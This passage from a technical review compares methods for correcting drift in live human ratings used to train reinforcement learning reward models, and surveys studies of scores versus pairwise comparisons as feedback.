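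The robot annotators could see their whole curve and correct it, which probably helped them keep one standard throughout an episode. GUIDE's evaluators couldn't go back, so their slips and late reactions remain in the data. Ji and Chen could still compare clips only with others from the same attempt, as Cabi and colleagues do. A full attempt in a maze contains 30 clips, which make 435 pairs. Even if an evaluator's standard moved by half the scale over ten minutes, it would move by only about 0.02 within an attempt.

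No comparisons would then connect separate attempts, a gap that the success loss fills for robots. A similar loss would be easy to add for the mazes, because the program already knows when the agent has found the treasure. The loss could require a score of at least 0.9 for the clip in which that happens and at most 0.7 for all others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This change would also limit the harm from the constant added to every reward, which preference labels don't determine. Each step before the treasure would earn at most 0.7 from the reward model and lose 1 point from the environment, so the agent would always lose reward by waiting beside the treasure. The robots didn't need this protection, since their episodes normally ran for the full 20 seconds and succeeding early earned them high rewards for longer. Ji and Chen could test the change by training new reward models on the existing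 ratings and resuming from the same checkpoints.

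## Can the raw signal be corrected and kept?

If researchers could estimate how an evaluator's standard changed, they could correct the ratings and keep their magnitudes. The corrected ratings would show, for example, that one mistake was ten times worse than another, which a preference label can't show. Researchers could also convert the corrected ratings into labels later, a step that can't be reversed.

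Some evidence suggests that size is worth keeping. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how much better one robot trajectory was than another. The robot learned significantly better from the slider than from plain choices, both in simulations and in a user study, although users found choosing slightly easier. However, they compared two trajectories directly, so they didn't have to keep their standard consistent from one minute to the next. GUIDE's ratings contain both size and drift, and removing only the drift is difficult.

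### Subtracting a running average

The simplest correction is to subtract the evaluator's recent average from each rating and fit the reward model to the difference. If an evaluator becomes 0.4 stricter, the ratings and their average both fall by 0.4, so the corrected ratings return to normal once the average covers only ratings given after the change.

This method assumes that the agent behaves about equally well in every window, which is false for an agent that learns. Suppose an agent wanders for five minutes and then heads for the goal for five. An evaluator whose standard never changes rates wandering 0.2 and heading for the goal 0.6, and the program subtracts the average of the previous 20 ratings. Wandering then gets a corrected rating of 0. The first clip of heading for the goal gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, but the average catches up within ten seconds, and the last 580 of the 600 clips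 also get 0. A regression model would score heading for the goal at 0.007, the average of its corrected ratings, so the correction removes almost all of the agent's real improvement from the data.

The damage is smaller when windows contain both behaviours. The table uses the earlier example, in which the evaluator's ratings dropped by 0.8 halfway through and the agent's exploration fell from 90 percent of the time to 10 percent. Its values hold if each window contains the typical mix of behaviours for its half of the session.

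| What the model fits | Score for exploring | Score for heading for the goal | Gap (true value 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.34 |
| Ratings minus the window's average | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Differences between ratings in the same window | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The scores in the last row are centred on zero by convention. Subtracting the window's average puts the two behaviours in the right order but keeps only about a third of the gap between them. Most exploring happens when exploring is normal, so its ratings are close to the window's average. The same is true of heading for the goal later on.

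Regression on differences, which Ji and Chen did not test, recovers the whole gap because it centres the model's scores as well as the ratings. A window with only one behaviour then does not constrain that behaviour's level, whereas the simpler method gives it a target of zero. Regression on differences still has no zero point, and it still connects distant moments through chains of windows.

A program can also divide the centred ratings by their standard deviation in the window, to correct for evaluators whose use of the scale widens or narrows over time. This assumes that behaviour varies equally in every window. If little happens for ten seconds and the ratings vary by only 0.02 because of an unsteady hand, the division makes that 0.02 count as much as a difference of 0.3 in a window where more happens. Setting a minimum for the divisor would prevent this, much as the no-preference margin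 does in Pref-GUIDE.

### Estimating what good and bad ratings look like

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, proposed a correction that estimates how each person rates good and bad behaviour. They first measured how consistently people rate the same behaviour when they see it twice, which the GUIDE recordings can't show directly.

In one study, 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged a robot arm that was trying to press a green button. Half called each move good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. Everyone watched 200 three-second clips, and the second hundred were identical to the first. The workers were not told this, and three robot experts who tried the study beforehand had not noticed the repetition.

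| Type of feedback | What counts as agreement | Average agreement with one's own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same answer | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that scalar feedback is about as consistent as binary feedback if mismatches of up to 2 points are allowed. That tolerance is generous, since a person picking numbers at random would meet it 40 percent of the time. But a person choosing randomly between good and bad would agree with themselves 50 percent of the time, so the comparison doesn't clearly favor the scale. They also found no significant difference in how well the two types correlated with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate, including the advantage.

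The repeated clips also provide evidence that rating levels can shift even when the behaviour is the same. Of the 45 people who used the scale, 41 changed their average rating by more than half a point (equivalent to 0.1 on GUIDE's scale) between the two halves, 25 upwards and 16 downwards. Ratings in the two halves differed significantly for 27 of the 45, compared with 15 of the 45 people who gave binary feedback. The study can't show whether people expect more from an improving agent, because the robot repeated the same performance.

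The correction is called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics). It sorts one person's ratings into a good group and a bad group as they arrive:

1. Put each of the first 20 ratings in the good group if it is above their average, and otherwise in the bad group.
2. Put each new rating in whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. STEADY measures this by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the ratings in one group to reproduce the other.
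3. Give the rating a weight. Ratings on the far side of their own group's average, away from the other group, get more than 1, and those on the near side get less.
4. If a rating lies within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, swap the lowest good rating with the highest bad one to separate the groups.
5. Train the agent on the weight, with a plus sign for good and a minus sign for bad.

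If a person's good ratings are normally distributed with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, and their bad ratings average 3, a 9 would become about +1.84. An evaluator who never rates anything below 5 can still give negative feedback, because the line between good and bad ratings depends on that person's own ratings.

Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. The possible returns ranged from −50 to 14.

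| Feedback used for training | How far its average return was below STEADY's |
|---|---|
| Binary | 4.22 |
| Scalar, positive if above 5 | 4.99 |
| Raw scalar, minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scalar, positive if above the average of a sliding window | 6.07 |

The sliding window did worst, even though the researchers tried lengths from 1 to 200 ratings before choosing 20. That fits the problem with running averages, which make a move's rating negative if it falls slightly below the recent average, even during a run of good moves. But the method also discarded the size of the ratings, so the result is only indirect evidence about regression on centred ratings.

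STEADY's lead shows that calibrating a scale to each person can make the numbers more useful than a binary choice, but not that STEADY can correct drift in ratings of a learning agent. Every agent learned from ratings of the same recorded robot, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study long-term changes. STEADY's good and bad groups also keep ratings from the whole session. If a stricter evaluator starts giving 4 to moves that used to get 8, STEADY will probably put them in the bad group with the old 3s. Dropping old ratings would help, but it would also split a steady evaluator's ratings of a consistently good agent into good and bad.

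Drift can also be reduced before it enters the data. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface that shows four previously scored trajectories beside each new one. Two have predicted returns close to the new trajectory's, and two follow a similar path. Users can revise the old scores or skip a trajectory that is hard to judge. About 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot to press a button, but the test involved only a handful of people. The interface would be impractical for live ratings given twice a second.

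### Changing the policy directly

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that depends on what the agent usually does. COACH doesn't try to predict ratings. After each rating f, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that probability fastest, and α sets the step size. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. The division compensates for the evaluator seeing, and therefore rating, common actions more often than rare ones.

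MacGlashan and colleagues argue that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the feedback equals Q(s, a) − v(s) on average. The function v can be anything that depends only on the state, and choosing v = V gives the advantage. It has no effect on the average update because

Σ π(s, a) × v(s) × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a) = v(s) × Σ ∇π(s, a) = 0

where the sums run over all actions in the state. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes must add up to 0. By the same reasoning, an evaluator's mood cancels out if it raises or lowers the ratings of all actions equally. But it does so only on average over many visits to similar states. In a ten-minute session, an evaluator who adds 0.3 to everything will still reinforce whichever actions the agent happens to try. This could matter with GUIDE's interface, where Zhang and colleagues record a rating at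 every step, even if the cursor is just resting.

The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action from camera images every 33 milliseconds. The program applied each rating to the decision from about 0.2 seconds earlier and, to a lesser degree, to the decisions before it. One of the researchers trained the robot to perform five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons. The test shows that the method can work, but because it had only one trainer, an expert, it provides little evidence about ordinary users.

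A robot trained with TAMER also unlearned a correct behaviour after being rewarded for it. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first gave many rapid rewards for staying near the ball, which added up to a large value, and then taught the robot to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after the trainer gave it one more reward.

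Suppose TAMER had learned to predict a reward of 4 for staying and 2 for driving forward. A reward of 1 for staying, though positive, would then lower the prediction for staying. Once that prediction fell below 2, driving forward would have the higher predicted reward. COACH avoids this because any positive rating makes the action more likely. GUIDE's regression has the same weakness as TAMER, because the predicted rating for good behaviour falls if an evaluator praises it less over time.

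COACH's guarantee depends on the kind of feedback. Shah and colleagues point out that the algorithm ignores the discount on future rewards, so it can settle on the wrong behaviour if a trainer rates only immediate reward or agreement with an intended policy. In one example, an agent can go right for a quick reward of about 10 or left for rewards that eventually add up to about 14. Going right is better if the discount factor is below 0.6, but COACH behaves as if it were 1. To correct this, their variant, E-COACH, gives less weight to later updates in an episode. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, E-COACH learned to maximise reward whether the feedback was based on immediate rewards, agreement with a policy, or advantages. TAMER failed with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages.

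COACH trains no reward model, which is the greater obstacle for GUIDE's second phase. It uses each rating once, to update the policy, so no network learns to rate new behaviour. When the evaluator leaves, the agent keeps its policy but has no human feedback to improve it further. Storing the ratings would not solve this, because they are relative to the agent's policy at the time, like the ratings of the virtual dog's detour.

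*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) partly addresses the problem of old ratings. Its algorithm, Deep COACH, stores short stretches of experience, along with how likely each action was when the agent took it, and learns from them repeatedly. If an action's probability has since risen from 0.2 to 0.8, the algorithm multiplies the update by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This accounts for how often the current policy would choose the action, but the rating is still relative to the old policy. Deep COACH trains only a policy, but according to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), it outperformed Deep TAMER and the original COACH on Minecraft tasks such as walking around the edge of a room, and needed much less feedback.

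### Adding time to the reward model

A reward model can also learn how the evaluator's standard changed. In a simple version, each minute of the session gets its own level b:

rating = r(clip) + b(minute) + noise

A ten-minute session needs only ten extra numbers. Fitting these numbers and r jointly by least squares gives the same gaps between clips as regressing on all the rating differences within each minute. In the example with exploring and heading for the goal, the model would recover the true gap of 0.30.

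This version can also restore the missing zero point. After the evaluator leaves, the program can use r(clip) plus the level from the last minute as the reward. This sum predicts how the evaluator would have rated the clip at the end of the session. But the model can separate the evaluator's standard from the agent's progress only if similar behaviour appears in different minutes. If the agent wandered only in the first half and headed for the goal only in the second, higher ratings in the second half could come from better behaviour or a more generous evaluator.

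One level per minute can't represent a reversal of preference, because it shifts all of that minute's clips equally. A network that takes the clip and the time as inputs, r(clip, t), can learn that exploring was better in the second minute and worse in the ninth. The program would then fix t at the end of the session for further training. But the agent may have nearly stopped exploring by then. If it explores 2 percent of the time, only about two of the last minute's 120 clips show exploring, so the network's estimate of how the evaluator now rates exploring would be mostly a guess.

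Son and colleagues tried a version of this with language models by adding the time of each comparison to the prompt, but it brought no meaningful improvement. Text in a prompt may be a weak way to represent time, so a small reward model with a separate time input could do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a network will use the information well.

Their main method weights recent comparisons more heavily. It extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons of its answers without a separate reward model. Applied to a reward model, the loss is

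loss = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log P(preferred item over rejected item)

where T is the present, t is the time of the comparison and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 time steps. If people reversed their preference halfway through 100 steps, comparisons from the newer half would have 93 percent of the total weight.

Pref-GUIDE can't follow such a reversal because it gives a label from the second minute as much weight as one from the ninth. In the earlier example, only about 18 percent of the relevant labels reflected the new preference. If a label's weight halved with each minute of age, those labels would have about 87 percent of the weight. A program could combine this discounting with local comparison, using the five-second windows to remove changes in level and the weights to follow changes in preference.

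Son and colleagues tested their method, NS-DPO, on simulated changes in preferences. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and another labelled the later ones. When the change came late and affected most of the comparisons, NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 percent more accurately than ordinary DPO, which had learned mostly outdated ones. In another experiment, opinions on global issues moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO reached accuracies above 60 percent, compared with about 55 percent for methods that ignored time. It did as well as DPO when preferences didn't change.

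Discounting reduces the effective amount of data. With a weight that halves every minute, ten minutes of feedback average out random noise about as well as three equally weighted minutes would. Son and colleagues' theoretical error bound also shrinks more slowly than the usual bounds for fixed preferences. For a given amount of drift, halving the bound takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. Their proof assumes that comparisons are available at every time step, and weights can't replace comparisons that an agent no longer generates.

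The method also assumes that an evaluator's latest preference is the one to follow. That is reasonable if they have learned more about the task, but not if they are tired. If an evaluator stopped paying attention in the last two minutes, the method would give their worst feedback the most influence.

Time alone can't distinguish these cases. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework in which feedback depends on the state of the person (such as their knowledge or exhaustion), the interface and the agent. A reward model for GUIDE could take as inputs the agent's recent success rate, to account for rising expectations, and the time since the cursor last moved, to detect inattention. During later training, the program would set these inputs to describe an alert evaluator watching a skilled agent. Metz and colleagues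 don't test such a model.

### The methods side by side

The table covers changes within one evaluator's session.

| Method | Change of level | Change of scale | Reversal of preference | Random noise | Must the person stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on raw ratings | Can reverse the ranking | Distorts the scores | Mixes old and new preferences | Averages out | No |
| Local preference labels | Removed | Order kept, but a narrow scale creates ties | Mixes old and new preferences | Subtraction increases it; the margin turns many errors into ties | No |
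| Ratings minus a running average | Removed, along with real improvement | Remains | Mixes old and new preferences | Averages out | No |
| The same, divided by the spread | Removed, along with real improvement | Removed if behaviour varies equally in each window | Mixes old and new preferences | Grows in quiet windows | No |
| Regression on differences | Removed | Remains | Mixes old and new preferences | Subtraction increases it | No |
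| STEADY | Can put good moves in the bad group | Partly corrected | Mixes old and new preferences | Uncertain ratings get less weight | No |
| COACH | Cancels on average | Changes the size of the updates | Follows the new preference | Averages out over many ratings | Yes, for further learning from feedback |
| Time as an input | Modelled if similar behaviour recurs | Modelled if the network is flexible enough | Modelled if both behaviours still occur | Needs more data to average out | No |
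| More weight on recent data | Old levels fade | Old scales fade | Follows the new preference if both behaviours still occur | Averages out less, since fewer data count | No |

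## What do other studies of scores against comparisons show?

People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one. That may be a good reason to ask people for comparisons, but it is no reason to derive comparisons from existing scores, as Pref-GUIDE does, because derived comparisons inherit the errors in the scores. Many studies collect scores from one group of people and comparisons from another, then train a different kind of model on each. If the models differ, the cause may be the kind of question people answered or the way their answers were used in training.

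Most of the experiments also used stored material or simulated feedback and did not test for changing standards. They mainly show how scores and comparisons differ when the standard stays fixed, which is when converting a live stream of rewards helps least.

### When people are asked to compare

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person either to answer with numbers or to pick the larger of two items. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

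| Task | Error when people compared | Error when scores were converted |
|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Frequency of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often people disagreed with one another. The difference between scores and comparisons was largest for distances. People's numerical estimates put the distances in the wrong order almost half the time, but people asked which distance was longer were usually right. Shah and colleagues suggest that people don't compare two items by scoring each one and then subtracting.

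Pref-GUIDE's labels are like those in the last column, since its evaluators gave numbers and never chose between two clips. The parallel isn't exact, because someone hovering a mouse may move it up when the agent is doing better than a moment ago, which is already a comparison. If evaluators often work this way, comparing neighbouring ratings would recover judgements they actually made. One-off distance estimates can't show whether they do.

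People also finished the comparison tasks faster. For the ages, the median time was 31 seconds, compared with 70 for scoring. However, comparing two items takes one answer and scoring them takes two.

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) did not find comparisons clearly more reliable than ratings. Sixteen students rated German-to-English translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose the better of two translations or said they had no preference. Some items appeared twice to test whether people agreed with themselves. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

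| Feedback | Agreement between people | Agreement with one's own earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| The same, standardised for each person | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Comparisons | 0.24 | 0.51 |

People were more consistent with themselves when comparing translations than when rating them, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Standardising each person's ratings, by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, gave the highest agreement between people. This corrects for differences between people but not for drift within a session. Kreutzer and colleagues used stored translations and did not report whether the repeated ratings moved in one direction.

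### Do converted ratings match direct comparisons?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, converted ratings into preferences and checked them against preferences that people gave directly. They used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of 13 people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared answers in pairs. The researchers combined three people's judgements for each answer or pair.

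| Converted ratings and direct comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Gave the same result, including a tie in both | 40.6% |
| Gave a tie in one and a preference in the other | 45.0% |
| Gave opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that scores and comparisons disagreed about 60 percent of the time, but most of those disagreements involved a tie. When both methods produced a preference, they agreed in about 66 percent of cases.

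Ordinary differences between people probably explain much of the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested how well one person's comparisons matched the combined view of three others, counting half a point if only one side recorded a tie, and found 62.7 percent agreement. Scoring the table above in the same way gives 63.1 percent. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table combines three people's answers on both sides, which should raise agreement. Still, it suggests that conversion is more faithful to people's preferences than the 60 percent figure implies.

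People seem to notice different things when they rate answers separately than when they compare them. In one example, both answers broke the instructions. People who rated them separately gave the longer answer a 2 and the shorter one a 4, mostly citing the broken instructions. Two of the three people who compared them preferred the longer answer, one because it made more sense and the other because the shorter one was boring.

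Bansal and colleagues had annotators rate two answers side by side, using the same scale as for separate ratings. The two sets of ratings disagreed on the order of the answers in 58 percent of 500 pairs. GUIDE's evaluators fall somewhere between these conditions because they see neighbouring clips one after another. The text experiments can't show which condition live rating resembles more, and they did not test whether anyone's standard changed.

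Comparing may not always be easier, either. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that learns from ratings of individual trajectories and tested it with simulated and human ratings. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), White and colleagues found that people used less mental effort and had greater task success when rating than when comparing. Their raters assigned each trajectory to one of several classes, which is simpler than adjusting a continuous scale twice a second.

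### What a score loses when it becomes a comparison

According to the *data processing inequality*, a result from information theory, processing data cannot add information about what the data measure. Turning two scores into a comparison keeps only their order, from which the scores can't be recovered. Shah and colleagues point out that this doesn't make scores better than comparisons collected directly from people, because those are new data. The inequality does apply to Pref-GUIDE, whose labels are derived from the ratings and add no information to them.

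However, the inequality applies only when the ratings are used as well as possible. A program that wrongly assumes a fixed standard, as GUIDE's regression may do, can learn less from the full numerical ratings than another program learns from just the order of nearby ones.

Shah and colleagues also work out when comparisons people are asked for should beat scores. In their model, each of d items has a fixed quality w, and n measurements are spread evenly over the items or over all pairs of items:

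score of item j = w(j) + error

comparison of items j and k = the sign of w(j) − w(k) + error

The errors are independent and normally distributed, with variance σ_c² for scores and σ_o² for comparisons. With enough data, the best method's worst-case squared error per item is

scores: d × σ_c² / n

comparisons: between 0.0008 × κ × d × σ_o² / n and (5 / κ²) × d × σ_o² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)). B is a known limit on how far any quality can be from zero, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With 100 scores of 10 items and σ_c = 0.2, for example, the squared error is 10 × 0.04 / 100 = 0.004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.06.

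Because both errors shrink at the same rate, the better method depends on how noisy each kind of answer is, not on the amount of data. A later paper by Shah and colleagues gives two thresholds for σ_c², each equal to σ_o² multiplied by a factor that depends only on σ_o and B. Comparisons are better above the higher threshold, and scores are better below the lower one. Between the two, the theory doesn't determine which is better.

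The formulas are too loose to show which method is better in most practical cases. Even at the most favourable value of κ, 0.25, the upper bound for comparisons is 400,000 times the lower bound. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers. When they combined five people's answers from the city task, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, where comparisons had been only slightly less noisy, the two methods had nearly equal error (0.358 against 0.350).

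Derived comparisons can't benefit from lower noise in this way. Subtracting one score from another already increases the random error, and the program then keeps only the sign of the result. For a difference of z standard deviations of its own error, the sign retains this share of the statistical information about the size of the difference:

φ(z)² / (Φ(z) × (1 − Φ(z)))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

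| True difference (in standard deviations of its error) | Information the sign retains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 1.5% |

When two clips are nearly equal in worth, 1,000 signs are therefore as informative as about 640 numerical differences. When they are three standard deviations apart, 1,000 signs are worth only about 15. The order is almost always right in that case, so the loss concerns how much better one clip is. (These figures leave out the no-preference margin.)

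### When the ratings themselves are distorted

Shah and colleagues assume that the average of many scores is an item's true quality. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, drop that assumption. (This Ji is not the co-author of Pref-GUIDE.) In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward, and the choice doesn't affect later situations. Ji and colleagues write a human rating as

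rating = h(r, ε)

where r is the true reward and ε is random noise. The average rating must rise with r, but it can rise unevenly. In their main example, the average is r². Two actions worth 0.1 and 0.2 then have average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.03 and is harder to detect through the noise.

Ji and colleagues prove that, with this distortion in the ratings, the reward lost by a standard learning algorithm may shrink no faster than 1/n^(1/4), where n is the amount of data, even if the data cover every action. If people's comparisons follow the undistorted Bradley-Terry model, the loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/2), provided the comparisons cover the best actions well enough. At these rates, halving the loss would take 16 times as much data with ratings, but only 4 times as much with comparisons.

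The advantage disappears when both kinds of feedback contain the same distortion. For one situation with two actions and average ratings between 0 and 1, Ji and colleagues prove that

samples needed with ratings / samples needed with comparisons < 0.25 × σ²

where σ² bounds the variance of the rating noise. With σ = 0.5, ratings need less than a sixteenth as many samples. Ji and colleagues conclude that the success of preference-based methods probably reflects less bias and uncertainty in people's comparisons, which is again an argument for asking.

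However, this last theorem would overstate the loss from converting ratings into comparisons. Its version of the Bradley-Terry model makes comparisons very noisy, so people choose the better action only 73 percent of the time even when the gap is 1, the largest possible. For the same gap, a program that compared two ratings with normally distributed errors (σ = 0.5) would choose correctly 92 percent of the time.

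Ji and colleagues treat changes over time in one person's rating of the same thing as random variation around a fixed average. Their results therefore don't cover an evaluator who steadily becomes stricter, which is the case Ji and Chen designed their conversion for.

### One set of scores, two ways to train

Three experiments come closer to testing conversion, because they derive both the numbers and the comparisons from the same scores. None of them used live human ratings or a changing standard.

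| Experiment | Source of the scores | Regression | Derived comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, robot tasks | True rewards | Much worse | Much better |
| The same, Atari games | True rewards, clipped | Better in some games | Better in others |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, translation quality (BLEU) | Automatic scores | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Bansal and colleagues, win rate judged by ratings | Ratings by GPT-3.5 | 47.7% | 46% |
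| Bansal and colleagues, win rate judged by comparisons | Ratings by GPT-3.5 | 43.9% | 45% |

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, one reward model learned to predict the true total reward of each clip, as calculated by a program, and another learned from comparisons based on these totals. Comparisons worked better in the robot tasks. Christiano and co-workers think this was because the rewards varied greatly in scale, which makes regression difficult. In the Atari games, they clipped the rewards so that the model effectively predicted only their sign, and neither method was consistently better.

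GUIDE's ratings always lie between −1 and 1, so Pref-GUIDE can't gain the same advantage from large differences in scale. The Atari result is the closer precedent in this respect, although GUIDE's ratings have magnitude as well as sign.

In their simulation, Kreutzer and colleagues replaced the human raters with an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how closely a translation matched a reference. They derived preferences from these scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. This produced soft labels that could not exceed 0.73, even for a perfect translation paired with a worthless one. The regression model's estimates correlated more strongly with translation errors than the preference model's did (−0.26 against −0.13, where a more negative value is better). Training a translation system with either reward model raised its score from 27.0 to the values in the table. Regression did better, but this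 may be partly because this conversion produces weak preference labels.

Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate answers, then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on preferences derived from those ratings. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the chosen answer beat one from an older OpenAI model. Which reward model had the higher win rate depended on whether GPT-3.5 judged by rating the answers or by comparing them. With 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the gap between the reward models is not convincing under either way of judging.

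The conversion did about as well as regression even though Bansal and colleagues discarded the 57 percent of derived comparisons that were ties. Christiano and colleagues kept ties, as Pref-GUIDE does, and note that ties give a reward model significant information as long as they are not too common. GPT-3.5's ratings were also coarse, mostly 5 or 6 out of 7, while a GUIDE evaluator can choose any position on the scale.

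*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* describes another way to use the order of ratings without making pairs. Its method, R4, turns a model's predictions for a group of trajectories into approximate, differentiable ranks and minimises the squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. With simulated feedback on several robot-walking tasks, R4 could outperform both rating-based and preference-based methods. However, to remove drift from a live stream, it would still have to rank only trajectories close together in time.

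### When people supply both kinds of feedback

Other studies train regression models on people's ratings and Bradley-Terry models on comparisons that people made separately. In Kreutzer and colleagues' main experiment, the ratings led to slightly better translations than the comparisons (28.1 vs. 27.8 BLEU). This agrees with their simulation, but the difference could come from what people were asked, how the models were trained, or both.

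Bansal and colleagues found that the method of evaluation can change which reward model performs best. They trained reward models on either ratings or comparisons by GPT-3.5, then had people judge the answers the models chose. The table shows how much each model raised the win rate above that of a randomly picked answer.

| Feedback used for training | Gain when people compared answers | Gain when people rated answers |
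|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

A reward model trained on comparisons looked much better when people compared answers, but not when they rated them. Ji and Chen avoid this problem in the mazes because finding the treasure or catching the hider doesn't depend on how anyone judges the agent.

With language models, the difference between the two training methods can be small. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) adds human preferences to an existing set of human ratings and tests the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which checks whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score.

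| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, with each pair weighted by the strength of the preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression first, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, regression and the best Bradley-Terry model performed about equally well, while the Bradley-Terry version without preference strength did worse. Pref-GUIDE also discards preference strength, but the difference between the two ratings in each GUIDE pair could substitute for it. Multiplying each pair's loss by this difference would make a gap of 0.6 count three times as much as a gap of 0.2. This weighting would not recover the overall level of the evaluator's ratings. It is also uncertain whether it would help, because the *HelpSteer2-Preference* annotators judged strength directly, and on written answers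 rather than live behaviour.

The best result came from using both kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) takes up this idea and defines six kinds of feedback in a common framework. A rating is a choice of one number for one trajectory, a comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and the other types include corrections and demonstrations.

*MAVRL* (2026) illustrates how ratings and comparisons can complement each other in a grid world, a simple simulated environment made of squares. Ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but the model sometimes gave a high reward to squares that the agent often passed through on the way to the goal. Training on both types together with demonstrations and stop signals produced a close reconstruction of the original reward. Because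 that model used all four types, we can't tell from this example how well ratings and comparisons would work without the other two. The example also had no live evaluator whose standard could change.

A program could likewise train on both GUIDE's raw ratings and the comparisons derived from them. The ratings might set the zero point, and the comparisons might correct the order of nearby clips. Unlike *HelpSteer2-Preference*, however, the program would have only one source of evidence, so both parts of the loss would contain the same mistakes.
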